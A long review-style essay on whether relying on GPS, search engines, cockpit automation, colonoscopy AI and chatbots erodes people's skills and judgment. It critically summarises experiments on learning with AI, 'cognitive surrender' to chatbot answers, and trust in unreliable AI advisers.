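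Poor navigators may use GPS more because they navigate poorly. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than other drivers rated theirs. But in their data, these self-ratings were a poor guide to ability. The ratings had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse on the new pairs. Some people could therefore have come to rely on GPS because they navigate badly, without realising that they do.

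A larger body of evidence links GPS use to a narrower loss of skill. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to know their environment less well, such as where landmarks are (a correlation of −0.18), and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). For wayfinding, which means choosing and following a route, the correlation was +0.07, with a plausible range from −0.28 to +0.41, too wide to show harm, benefit or the absence of either. The reviewers judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

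The review's findings also differed by study design. All five studies that asked people about their GPS habits found that heavier users knew less about an environment. Among experiments that had people use either GPS or another method, two found that GPS users did worse, two found that they did better, and two found no difference. This pattern could arise because people with a poor grasp of their surroundings choose to use GPS. It could also arise if GPS causes harm that takes years to appear, which a single session would miss.

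Two recent studies make lasting harm look less likely. Yavuz and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance*, tested 822 people in the US on a mobile game that predicts wayfinding in real streets, and found no association between performance and reliance on GPS. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older drivers who depended more on GPS had less confidence in their sense of direction but did not do worse on measures of navigation. It suggests that these drivers may have developed their spatial skills long before GPS became common. If so, we can infer little from their results about people who have never driven without it.

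### Search engines

The best-known work on search engines is *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one of its four experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected to be able to look the statements up again remembered fewer of them. In another experiment, people remembered where the computer had stored a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

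Many people took this as evidence that Google was ruining memory. The Psychologist pointed out at the time that the research did not involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend. There was also no sign of permanent damage. The participants may only have decided, sensibly, not to memorise something they expected to be saved.

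A different part of the work later failed to replicate. In one experiment, Sparrow and colleagues had asked people hard trivia questions and then timed them as they named the colours of printed words. People were slower when the words related to computers, which the researchers took to mean that the questions had made them think of computers. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reran 21 experiments for *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, and this was one of the eight that did not replicate. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the first round and 0.45 after the team added more participants. Results like these could easily occur if there were no effect.

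The failure casts doubt on the idea that a hard question makes people think of a search engine. It is not evidence about whether people forget what they expect a computer to save, because the team did not rerun those experiments. Schooler and Storm tested that effect in a 2021 paper, *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*. Their results suggest that people forget more of what they save when they trust the tool to keep it.

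Forgetting trivia does little harm to people's ability to weigh evidence, but overestimating their own knowledge could do much more, because people who think they already understand a question have no reason to study it. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found signs of such overestimation in the nine experiments of *Searching for Explanations*. They had some people look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while others did no search. When everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, the searchers rated themselves higher.

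Fisher and colleagues also gave a comparison group the same text without the search, to check whether reading good explanations was enough to raise people's confidence. The searchers still rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. The researchers conclude that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. They measured confidence within a single session, so they did not show that searching makes people worse at explaining things or that the overconfidence lasts.

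It isn't clear that chatbots have the same effect. According to Dolan, Cash and colleagues warn in their review that people may come to remember an AI's ideas as their own. The voter could then feel that she had worked out her position on the minimum wage when she had only read it. But Dolan also reports that in Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who learned from an AI's summary felt less ownership of what they knew than people who used an ordinary search. They may have been more aware that they hadn't done the work themselves.

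### Airline pilots

Airline pilots spend most of a modern flight supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how this had affected pilots' ability to fly without the computers. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, gave them routine and unusual situations, and varied how much automation they could use. They graded the flying and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

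The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of where the aircraft was without a map display. They also had difficulty deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

The same pilots kept one part of the job and struggled with another, which suggests that skills of hand and eye, once thoroughly learned, can survive years of light use, while the ability to keep a mental picture of the situation is more fragile. But Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group who had flown without automation, so the thinking tasks may just be harder, and the pilots may have been no better at them twenty years earlier.

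Pilots who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. So the automation may have mattered less than what each pilot did while it was on. A pilot who follows the flight in her head and predicts the computer's next step is still practising. This too is only a correlation, among 16 people, and finding the thinking hard might be what makes some pilots' minds wander.

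### Doctors using AI in colonoscopy

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the study of endoscopists that Cash and colleagues cite. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths during the examination. From then on, whether a doctor used it depended on the date of the appointment.

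| Examinations | Number of patients | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The later patients may have been healthier, so Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, including age and sex. After this adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later patients than in the earlier ones. They could not adjust for everything that affects a patient's chance of having one.

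Doctors using AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found alone a few months before. If the tool works at all, something else must have lowered detection. The cause could be a loss of skill too large for the tool to make up for, or equally a change in the patients or in working conditions. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, so doctors may have been more tired or more hurried.

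Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may still have been able to spot adenomas but searched less carefully because they were used to a tool that would alert them. A study that withdrew the tool for several months and kept measuring their performance could help distinguish lost skill from less careful searching.

### Which skills suffered

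In most of this research, the losses were narrow. Satellite navigation use was associated with weaker knowledge of places but no clear loss in the ability to find a route. People who expected a computer to save a statement forgot the statement but remembered where to find it. Pupils taught with calculators showed no detectable loss, except for the youngest and perhaps the weakest. None of these studies found the general decline in thinking that journalists have predicted with each new tool, although few of the researchers looked for one. The lack of such a finding fits the distinction Cash and colleagues draw between learned skills and basic abilities.

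The pilots' monitoring and judgment seem to have suffered more than their routine work, and Fisher's searchers became worse judges of their own knowledge. But pupils who used calculators solved problems slightly better than the others, and problem solving takes more judgment than multiplication. The colonoscopy study does not separate the two kinds of work, because finding an adenoma takes both a practised eye and sustained attention.

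A better predictor may be what the tool leaves for the person to do. A pupil with a calculator still has to read the problem, decide whether to multiply or divide, and notice if the result is absurd. She may get more practice at these skills because she spends less time on sums. A pilot in an automated cockpit is left to watch a system that nearly always works, which she can do without paying full attention. A driver with GPS doesn't need to look at landmarks, and heavy users noticed them less. No study has tested this explanation across tools, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits results we already know. If it is right, a voter who gets a verdict from a chatbot is closer to the inattentive pilot than to the pupil, because all she has left to do is decide whether to believe it.

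The research also suggests that learners are more at risk than people who already have a skill. Calculators harmed children who were still learning arithmetic, while pilots who had learned to fly by hand kept that ability with little practice. Prior skill may have protected the older drivers too. If this pattern holds, the voter is at less risk than her son. The Polish doctors are the main evidence against it, which is another reason to want a better study of them.

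### How far the comparison with AI verdicts goes

A calculator is unusually safe to rely on because anyone who doubts that 19 times 21 is 399 can work it out on paper, and two calculators will agree. The user gives up only some labour. Two chatbots may disagree about whether to raise the minimum wage, and a voter cannot settle that on paper because part of the answer depends on her values.

GPS is nearly as easy to check, since a driver usually finds out by the end of the journey whether the directions were right. Colonoscopy is harder to check, because a doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel. Researchers noticed the fall in Poland only because the centres had kept records of how often doctors found adenomas. Nobody keeps a comparable record of a voter's political judgments, and it is hard to say what it would measure.

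The EEF recommends teaching pupils to estimate, so that they can tell when a calculator's answer must be wrong. The voter could do something similar by asking herself what a large rise would do to the café where she has lunch. But she might be tempted to ask the chatbot to check its own answer. A calculator doesn't create that temptation, because it does one narrow task and cannot check whether she pressed the right keys.

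Unlike a calculator, a chatbot usually gives reasons for its answer, and it can produce more if a voter objects. This could make it riskier than any of the earlier tools, since a fluent case for a conclusion may stop her from looking for the case against it. It could also make it safer, because she can ask it for the best objection to its answer or have it quiz her on the arguments, which she can't do with a calculator or satnav. She might then get more practice at reasoning than she would have had from a newspaper editorial. We can't judge from the older tools which of these effects is larger, because none of them could argue.

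Finally, schools and airlines helped keep up arithmetic and hand-flying skills after automation. Schools went on teaching children to calculate, and often tested them without calculators. Airlines put pilots through regular checks in simulators. This gave people practice that daily life no longer required, and it may explain some of the reassuring results above. Most adults have no similar required practice in political or moral reasoning after they leave school.

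## How people perform without AI after using it

Since 2023, several teams have studied the effects of relying on a chatbot by letting some people use one, taking it away, and giving everyone the same test, mostly in mathematics, reading and coursework. In most of these experiments, people who had used AI did worse than people who had worked without it, but in a few they did better. The result seems to depend on what the AI gave them and on what the comparison group did in the meantime.

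### Taking the assistant away

Grace Liu and colleagues ran three such randomised experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. All three followed the same plan as the fractions experiment with 354 people. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar during practice but not for the last three problems. They knew from the instructions that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same however many problems they solved.

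The percentages below are for the three unaided problems.

| Experiment | Recruited | Analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In every experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved fewer problems than people who had worked alone. The researchers counted skipped problems as wrong answers, so part of each gap comes from people giving up. But the AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted. In the 354-person experiment, they got about 71% of those right, compared with 83% for the group that had worked alone.

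That experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people with AI could pass that bar by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. If everyone excluded had failed all three final problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55% and eliminate the gap. This is a worst case, but people who can't solve three problems out of twelve probably wouldn't have done well on the last three.

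Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in the experiment with 667 people. Everyone first solved three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who got none right and a few who failed an attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group without AI. The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the AI group lost theirs.

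The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and Cohen's d fell from 0.45 to 0.20. Each person had three problems, so a six-point gap is roughly one extra failure for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore comes from the smaller fractions experiment, which had uneven exclusions, and the reading experiment.

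Even the six-point gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, and one of the three test problems was an exact repeat of one they had practised.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the larger fractions experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved in final test | Change since pretest | Skipped in final test |
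|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Never had one | – | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

The loss occurred mostly among people who mainly asked for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had an assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose to ask for answers may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this result doesn't establish that hints are harmless or that getting answers caused the loss. The four groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, so it measured skill crudely and didn't measure diligence at all.

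The results for people who ignored the assistant are a good reason for caution. These people solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had an assistant. Both groups worked without help, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more conscientious to begin with. The people who copied may have been less skilled or less conscientious from the start.

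A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to get hints or answers, and the experiment in Turkey comes close to that. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students either no AI or one of two tools that ran on GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other gave hints without giving away the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial ran in about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions.

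Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI. Students with the tutor version scored 127% higher than the unaided group in practice, but about the same in the exam. Because the experiment was randomised, it is much better evidence than the self-reports about fractions that a tool's design matters. It is less encouraging about tutoring, since the gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

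Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Bastani works, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. This supports the erosion argument's premise that people don't notice what they are losing.

### Reading and studying with AI

The reading experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to reasoning about contested questions than fraction problems are, because most of its questions presented two short texts that disagreed. For example, one text might argue that a protected bus lane would slow commuters down, and the other that studies showing this stop too early to see the benefits. Participants then chose which of four replies the second author would most likely make to the first. They answered one question alone, then five either with or without GPT-5, and then three more alone.

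People who had lost the assistant were worse at working out how an opponent would reply (d = 0.42), which is one of the abilities the voter needs. They also skipped more questions. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

Practice may again explain some of the gap. Several questions follow the same template, so people who answered five of them unaided could have learned what kind of reply was usually correct. The experiment was also the smallest of the three, and a single pretest question can't establish that the groups were equally good readers.

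In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. He let half of them use ChatGPT and told the other half not to use any AI. In a surprise multiple-choice test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5% (Cohen's d = 0.68). The gap was larger on technical topics (d = 0.92) than on ethics and society (d = 0.45), though the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

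The trial has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Barcaui didn't test anyone straight after the talks, so the ChatGPT users may have forgotten more or learned less in the first place. He assigned each student one topic but tested everyone on the whole set, so many questions probably covered topics that a student had only heard classmates present. He also didn't check whether the half assigned to work without AI avoided it. If some of them used it, the true effect could be larger than the one he measured.

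The ChatGPT users said they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. (The test statistic Barcaui reports for this difference is less than half of what his averages imply, so there is a mistake somewhere in these figures.) When he adjusted for study time, the gap in scores fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. Whether to adjust depends on the question being asked. People use chatbots largely to save time, and if they learn less because they stop sooner, that is still a consequence of using one. A student might also reasonably accept a lower score to save two and a half hours.

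Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with web search in seven experiments and found that chatbot users wrote thinner advice. To test whether this was because the chatbot had told them less, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts about planting a vegetable garden, either as a summary or as a set of linked websites (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). People who read the summary still wrote poorer advice. People also wrote poorer advice after reading Google's AI summaries than after reading the ordinary results below them.

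*AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), infoDOCKET's summary of the paper, reports that 1,501 people who didn't know how the writers had done their research found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes another experiment, more relevant to AI verdicts, in which she and Yun tested a chatbot that supplied live links alongside its summaries. Once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to look at the sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used Google. If a chatbot cites five employment studies under its verdict on the minimum wage, a voter can check the verdict against them, but on this evidence she probably won't.

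Hedrih points out that participants were paid the same whatever they wrote, and that the friend they advised in the early experiments was imaginary. They had little reason to try hard, although the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally. Melumad and Yun also judged people mainly by the advice they wrote. Short, generic advice could mean that someone knew little or that they didn't feel like writing more.

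Unlike the students in Turkey, the people who had learned from a chatbot said they had learned less. A page of correctly solved problems may look more like progress than a two-minute summary does. If so, whether people notice that they learn less with AI depends on the task, and proponents of the erosion argument can't simply assume that people don't notice.

### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) attracted far more attention than any of these studies but is weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had people write essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. Information Age's *Using ChatGPT can dull your brain* reports that the ChatGPT users remembered their essays poorly, misquoted them and felt less ownership of them. They also showed weaker connectivity between brain regions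 than people who wrote without any tool.

When a chatbot writes part of people's essays, they naturally show less of the brain activity that goes with writing, and this doesn't mean their brains have changed. The more interesting result is that ChatGPT users' brain activity did not fully return to normal when they had to write alone in a final session. But the people they were compared with had already written three essays unaided, so they had practice that the ChatGPT users lacked.

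*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the study by Kosmyna and colleagues had too few participants for the number of comparisons it made, which raises the chance that a significant result is a fluke. It also finds problems in the analysis of the brain recordings and contradictions in the paper. Kosmyna and colleagues report in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group in the final session, and report the reverse in another. Their study adds little to what the randomised trials have already found.

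Surveys have the advantage of covering ordinary use over months or years. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their AI use and habits of mind. Heavier users reported less reflection, less desire to understand why things work and less critical thinking. The link with reflection was the strongest, with a coefficient of −0.66 on a scale where −1 usually means a perfect negative relationship. Students with more AI experience were no better protected.

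As with Michael Gerlich's survey, causation could run the other way, since students who never liked to reflect have more reason to use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found "associations rather than causation," but they write of "effects" elsewhere in the paper.

The same doubt applies to a survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025). As Choudhuri and colleagues describe it, workers who had more confidence in AI did less critical thinking during their tasks. They may have been complacent, or they may have sensibly trusted AI most on the tasks it did well. In either case, the survey covers how much people think while they have the AI, not what happens to the voter when she doesn't have it.

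People are also poor judges of their own mental effort. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which students who used ChatGPT reported becoming more engaged with the material but scored lower on a test than students who studied in the usual way. If Choudhuri and colleagues had only surveyed the ChatGPT users and not tested them, AI would have seemed to help them.

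### Experiments in which AI users did better

Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Not Cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters, some with AI and some without. Those who practised with AI improved more on a later letter they wrote alone, even though they spent less time practising and typed less. People who only saw an example written by AI, and could not edit it, improved about as much. This directly challenges the idea that people learn in proportion to their effort.

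AI help also improved learning in a mathematics experiment. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested 274 people and found learning gains of 17% among those who received help written by ChatGPT, compared with under 2% among those who got no help. The ChatGPT group also gained more than people who received help written by human tutors, though that difference could be due to chance.

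Reviews that pool many trials find a benefit on average. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined twelve randomised trials of chatbots as personal study aids, with 955 students. The average benefit for theoretical knowledge was 0.53 on a scale like Cohen's d. But results varied so much between trials that the reviewers would expect the true effect in a new setting to fall anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, a range that includes both serious harm and enormous benefit. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

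*The calculator analogy* describes four larger meta-analyses from 2025, which link AI use to better achievement and, more modestly, to better higher-order reasoning. In one of them, the effects on students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile than the effects on knowledge. These pooled averages are evidence about unaided performance only if the students were tested without AI. If they could use AI on the test, the results resemble the 127% gain in Turkey, which disappeared in the unaided exam.

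### Why the results differ

In some of these experiments, people could have the AI do exactly what the test later required of them. Anyone who typed "answer?" into the fractions sidebar got the solution and could move on. The students in Turkey could do much the same with the ordinary chatbot, and the harm largely disappeared when the tool withheld answers. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of online mentoring for disadvantaged students, also found that AI could help students control their own learning when the rules barred it from supplying answers. Those students had other support as well, so the benefit can't be attributed to the AI alone.

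People in Lira's experiment learned from a finished cover letter, so withholding answers can't be the whole explanation. A reader can see how a letter opens, what it leaves out and how it deals with a career gap, whereas the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve it. Similarly, a bare verdict that the minimum wage should rise doesn't show the reasoning behind it, but a voter might learn something about argument from reading a well-made case for raising it. She would learn less about weighing evidence, because a one-sided case doesn't show her what its author ignored.

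What the comparison group did matters just as much. In the fractions and Turkish experiments, people without AI were solving problems, which is a very good way to learn mathematics. Barcaui's students without AI studied for almost six hours. But in the experiment with ChatGPT-written help, people who got no help learned almost nothing, so the AI had little learning to displace. The same chatbot could therefore harm a voter who would otherwise have read the employment studies and help one who would have read nothing.

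The quality of the model seems to matter less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between ChatGPT versions, or between short and long periods of use. Such comparisons can easily miss a real difference, so they don't show that today's far more capable models have the same effects. But a better model may not prevent the harm from copying answers. The fractions assistant had the correct solutions in advance, and people who relied on it for answers still did worst afterwards.

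### Disputed questions and months of use

These experiments barely test how people reason about contested questions. Kosmyna and colleagues had people defend a position in essays on questions such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support, but their study is too weak to show much. Liu and colleagues asked participants to predict what an author would say about bus lanes and marked the predictions right or wrong, so participants didn't have to decide whether the bus lane was a good idea. Barcaui's questions on ethics and society were also multiple choice. Trials of AI fact-checking come closer, but they mostly use claims that fact-checkers have already settled.

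The effects could be weaker on contested questions. Few people care about the answer to a fraction problem, especially when they earn the same for skipping it, whereas a voter may care a great deal about the minimum wage. She may also disagree with the chatbot and argue back, which people are unlikely to do over fractions. In addition, the people who solved fractions alone learned from seeing the correct solution after each mistake. The voter gets no such correction when she reasons badly, so working alone may teach her less, and she would then miss less by asking the chatbot.

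The experiments were also short. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the impairment would last even a few hours. The impairment might build up over years of daily use, or it might mostly be awkwardness in the first few minutes without help. *The calculator analogy* notes that no longitudinal studies of long-term effects exist yet. The Polish colonoscopy study followed professionals for three months after an AI tool arrived, but had no control group.

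A proper long-term trial would need some people to avoid AI for months, and such people are getting harder to find. About 62% of Barcaui's students frequently used ChatGPT or similar tools before his trial began.

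## Whether people weigh an AI's answer or simply adopt it

In the larger fractions experiment, people who mainly asked the assistant for answers lost most. But someone who gets an answer can still examine it. If the voter checks the chatbot's verdict against what she knows about wages and shops in her town, she gets some of the practice she would otherwise miss. The erosion argument is much stronger if people usually adopt an AI's answer than if they usually weigh it.

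### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people to test whether people weigh an AI's answer or simply adopt it. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions in advance. Participants tried seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

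Participants with AI could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on each puzzle, but they did not have to use it or agree with it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In Study 1, 121 people worked without AI, and 238 had the chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

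| Study 1 | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People with the chatbot were also 11.7 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

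Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person delegates part of the work but keeps control of the reasoning. Nave's example of offloading, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is using a calculator for one step of a problem. Risko and Gilbert define offloading more broadly, so that surrender is an extreme form of it. By Shaw and Nave's account, the voter surrendered, and would have been offloading only if she had judged the employment studies herself.

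Shaw and Nave separated surrender from offloading by looking at cases where someone consulted the chatbot about a puzzle and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases, people gave the chatbot's answer, which the researchers count as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, which the researchers count as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

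These labels describe results, but surrender is supposed to be a way of thinking. Someone could have worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle alone, reached 10 cents, and then taken the chatbot's 10 cents as confirmation. Shaw and Nave would count that as surrender. This probably happened often, because the faulty chatbot gave the same wrong answers that people tend to reach by themselves, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

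The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. So in roughly a quarter of these consultations, the chatbot led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved, which is a large effect but much smaller than the 79.8% suggests.

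### Pay, feedback and who resisted

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 suggests that people can weigh an AI's answers better than they usually do. To make participants more careful, the researchers gave some of them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without the rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

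Even so, the paid group followed most of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they faced without it. Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so their results don't show which of the two helped.

People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Study 1, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. People whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation higher had odds about three quarters lower, perhaps because people who can solve a puzzle themselves notice when the chatbot is wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

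Some participants resisted the chatbot's influence by rarely or never consulting it. In Study 2, which put some participants under time pressure, 170 of the 485 used the chatbot at most once, and their accuracy didn't depend on whether it was right. They trusted AI less than the regular users did, but scored no higher on intelligence.

### When adopting the answer pays off

One objection is that following a source that is usually right is sensible, and that "surrender" is a loaded word for it. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that surrender "is not inherently irrational." In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says it makes sense when the AI is right.

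The results of Study 1 allow a rough calculation of how good the AI has to be. If it is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people with access to it will on average solve

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent of them.

People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time, since (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36. The researchers had rigged it to fail on every second puzzle, so it was right about half the time, and people still did better with it than alone (about 51% against 46%).

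How accurate a chatbot must be to help people depends on how well they do by themselves. In Study 3, the break-even accuracy was about 31% for people who got no pay or feedback and 53% for people who got both, who solved far more puzzles unaided and so had more to lose from bad advice. A chatbot that was right 45% of the time would have helped the first group and harmed the second.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a chatbot the same way however accurate it was. They would probably check a nearly perfect one even less, and might stop using one they knew to be wrong most of the time. The calculation also covers only immediate accuracy, not the effect on people's own skill.

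For puzzles like these, the objection succeeds. Shaw and Nave had to instruct the chatbot to make its mistakes, and someone who only wants correct answers would do well to adopt the ones it normally gives. This reasoning fails for contested questions, because every number in the calculation comes from marking answers right or wrong. Nobody can mark a verdict that the minimum wage should rise, so the voter can't know whether her chatbot is above or below the break-even point. Following it might still be wise, but it has no record on such questions that she could use to justify doing so.

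### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to meet the same objection in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

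In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The second study also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

The researchers then paid some people 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. These people declined to answer 41% of the questions without AI but only 8% with it. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search results.

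Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain why people relied on the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and people have good reason to expect a chatbot to know about films. Three newer models that the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. The experiments therefore show that relying on an AI can lead people to wrong answers, but not that relying on it was unreasonable.

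Their more important finding is about people's willingness to suspend judgment, which Huemer recommends when experts disagree. If people stop saying "I don't know" once an answer is available, chatbots could leave them with confident opinions on questions where he thinks they should have none. It is uncertain how far this applies to the minimum wage, because someone who will accept any guess about the colour of a uniform may be more careful about a vote.

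### Learning when not to trust an AI

People might become more selective as they learn how reliable their chatbot is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. In the first four conversations, some participants' chatbots always argued for the correct answer, while others' always argued for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the chatbot persuaded people in the fifth.

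When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People trusted the chatbot at first and stopped only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

A voter almost never gets such evidence on a contested question, so she could take bad advice for years without finding out. Suppose her state raises the minimum wage and two restaurants close. She can't tell whether they would have closed anyway, and even if the increase was to blame, she may think it was worth it.

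Shaw suggests in his interview with The Capitol Forum that feedback on other tasks could make this worse. People who see that an AI writes working code may come to trust it, and then rely on it in areas where it is less accurate and they can't see its mistakes. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

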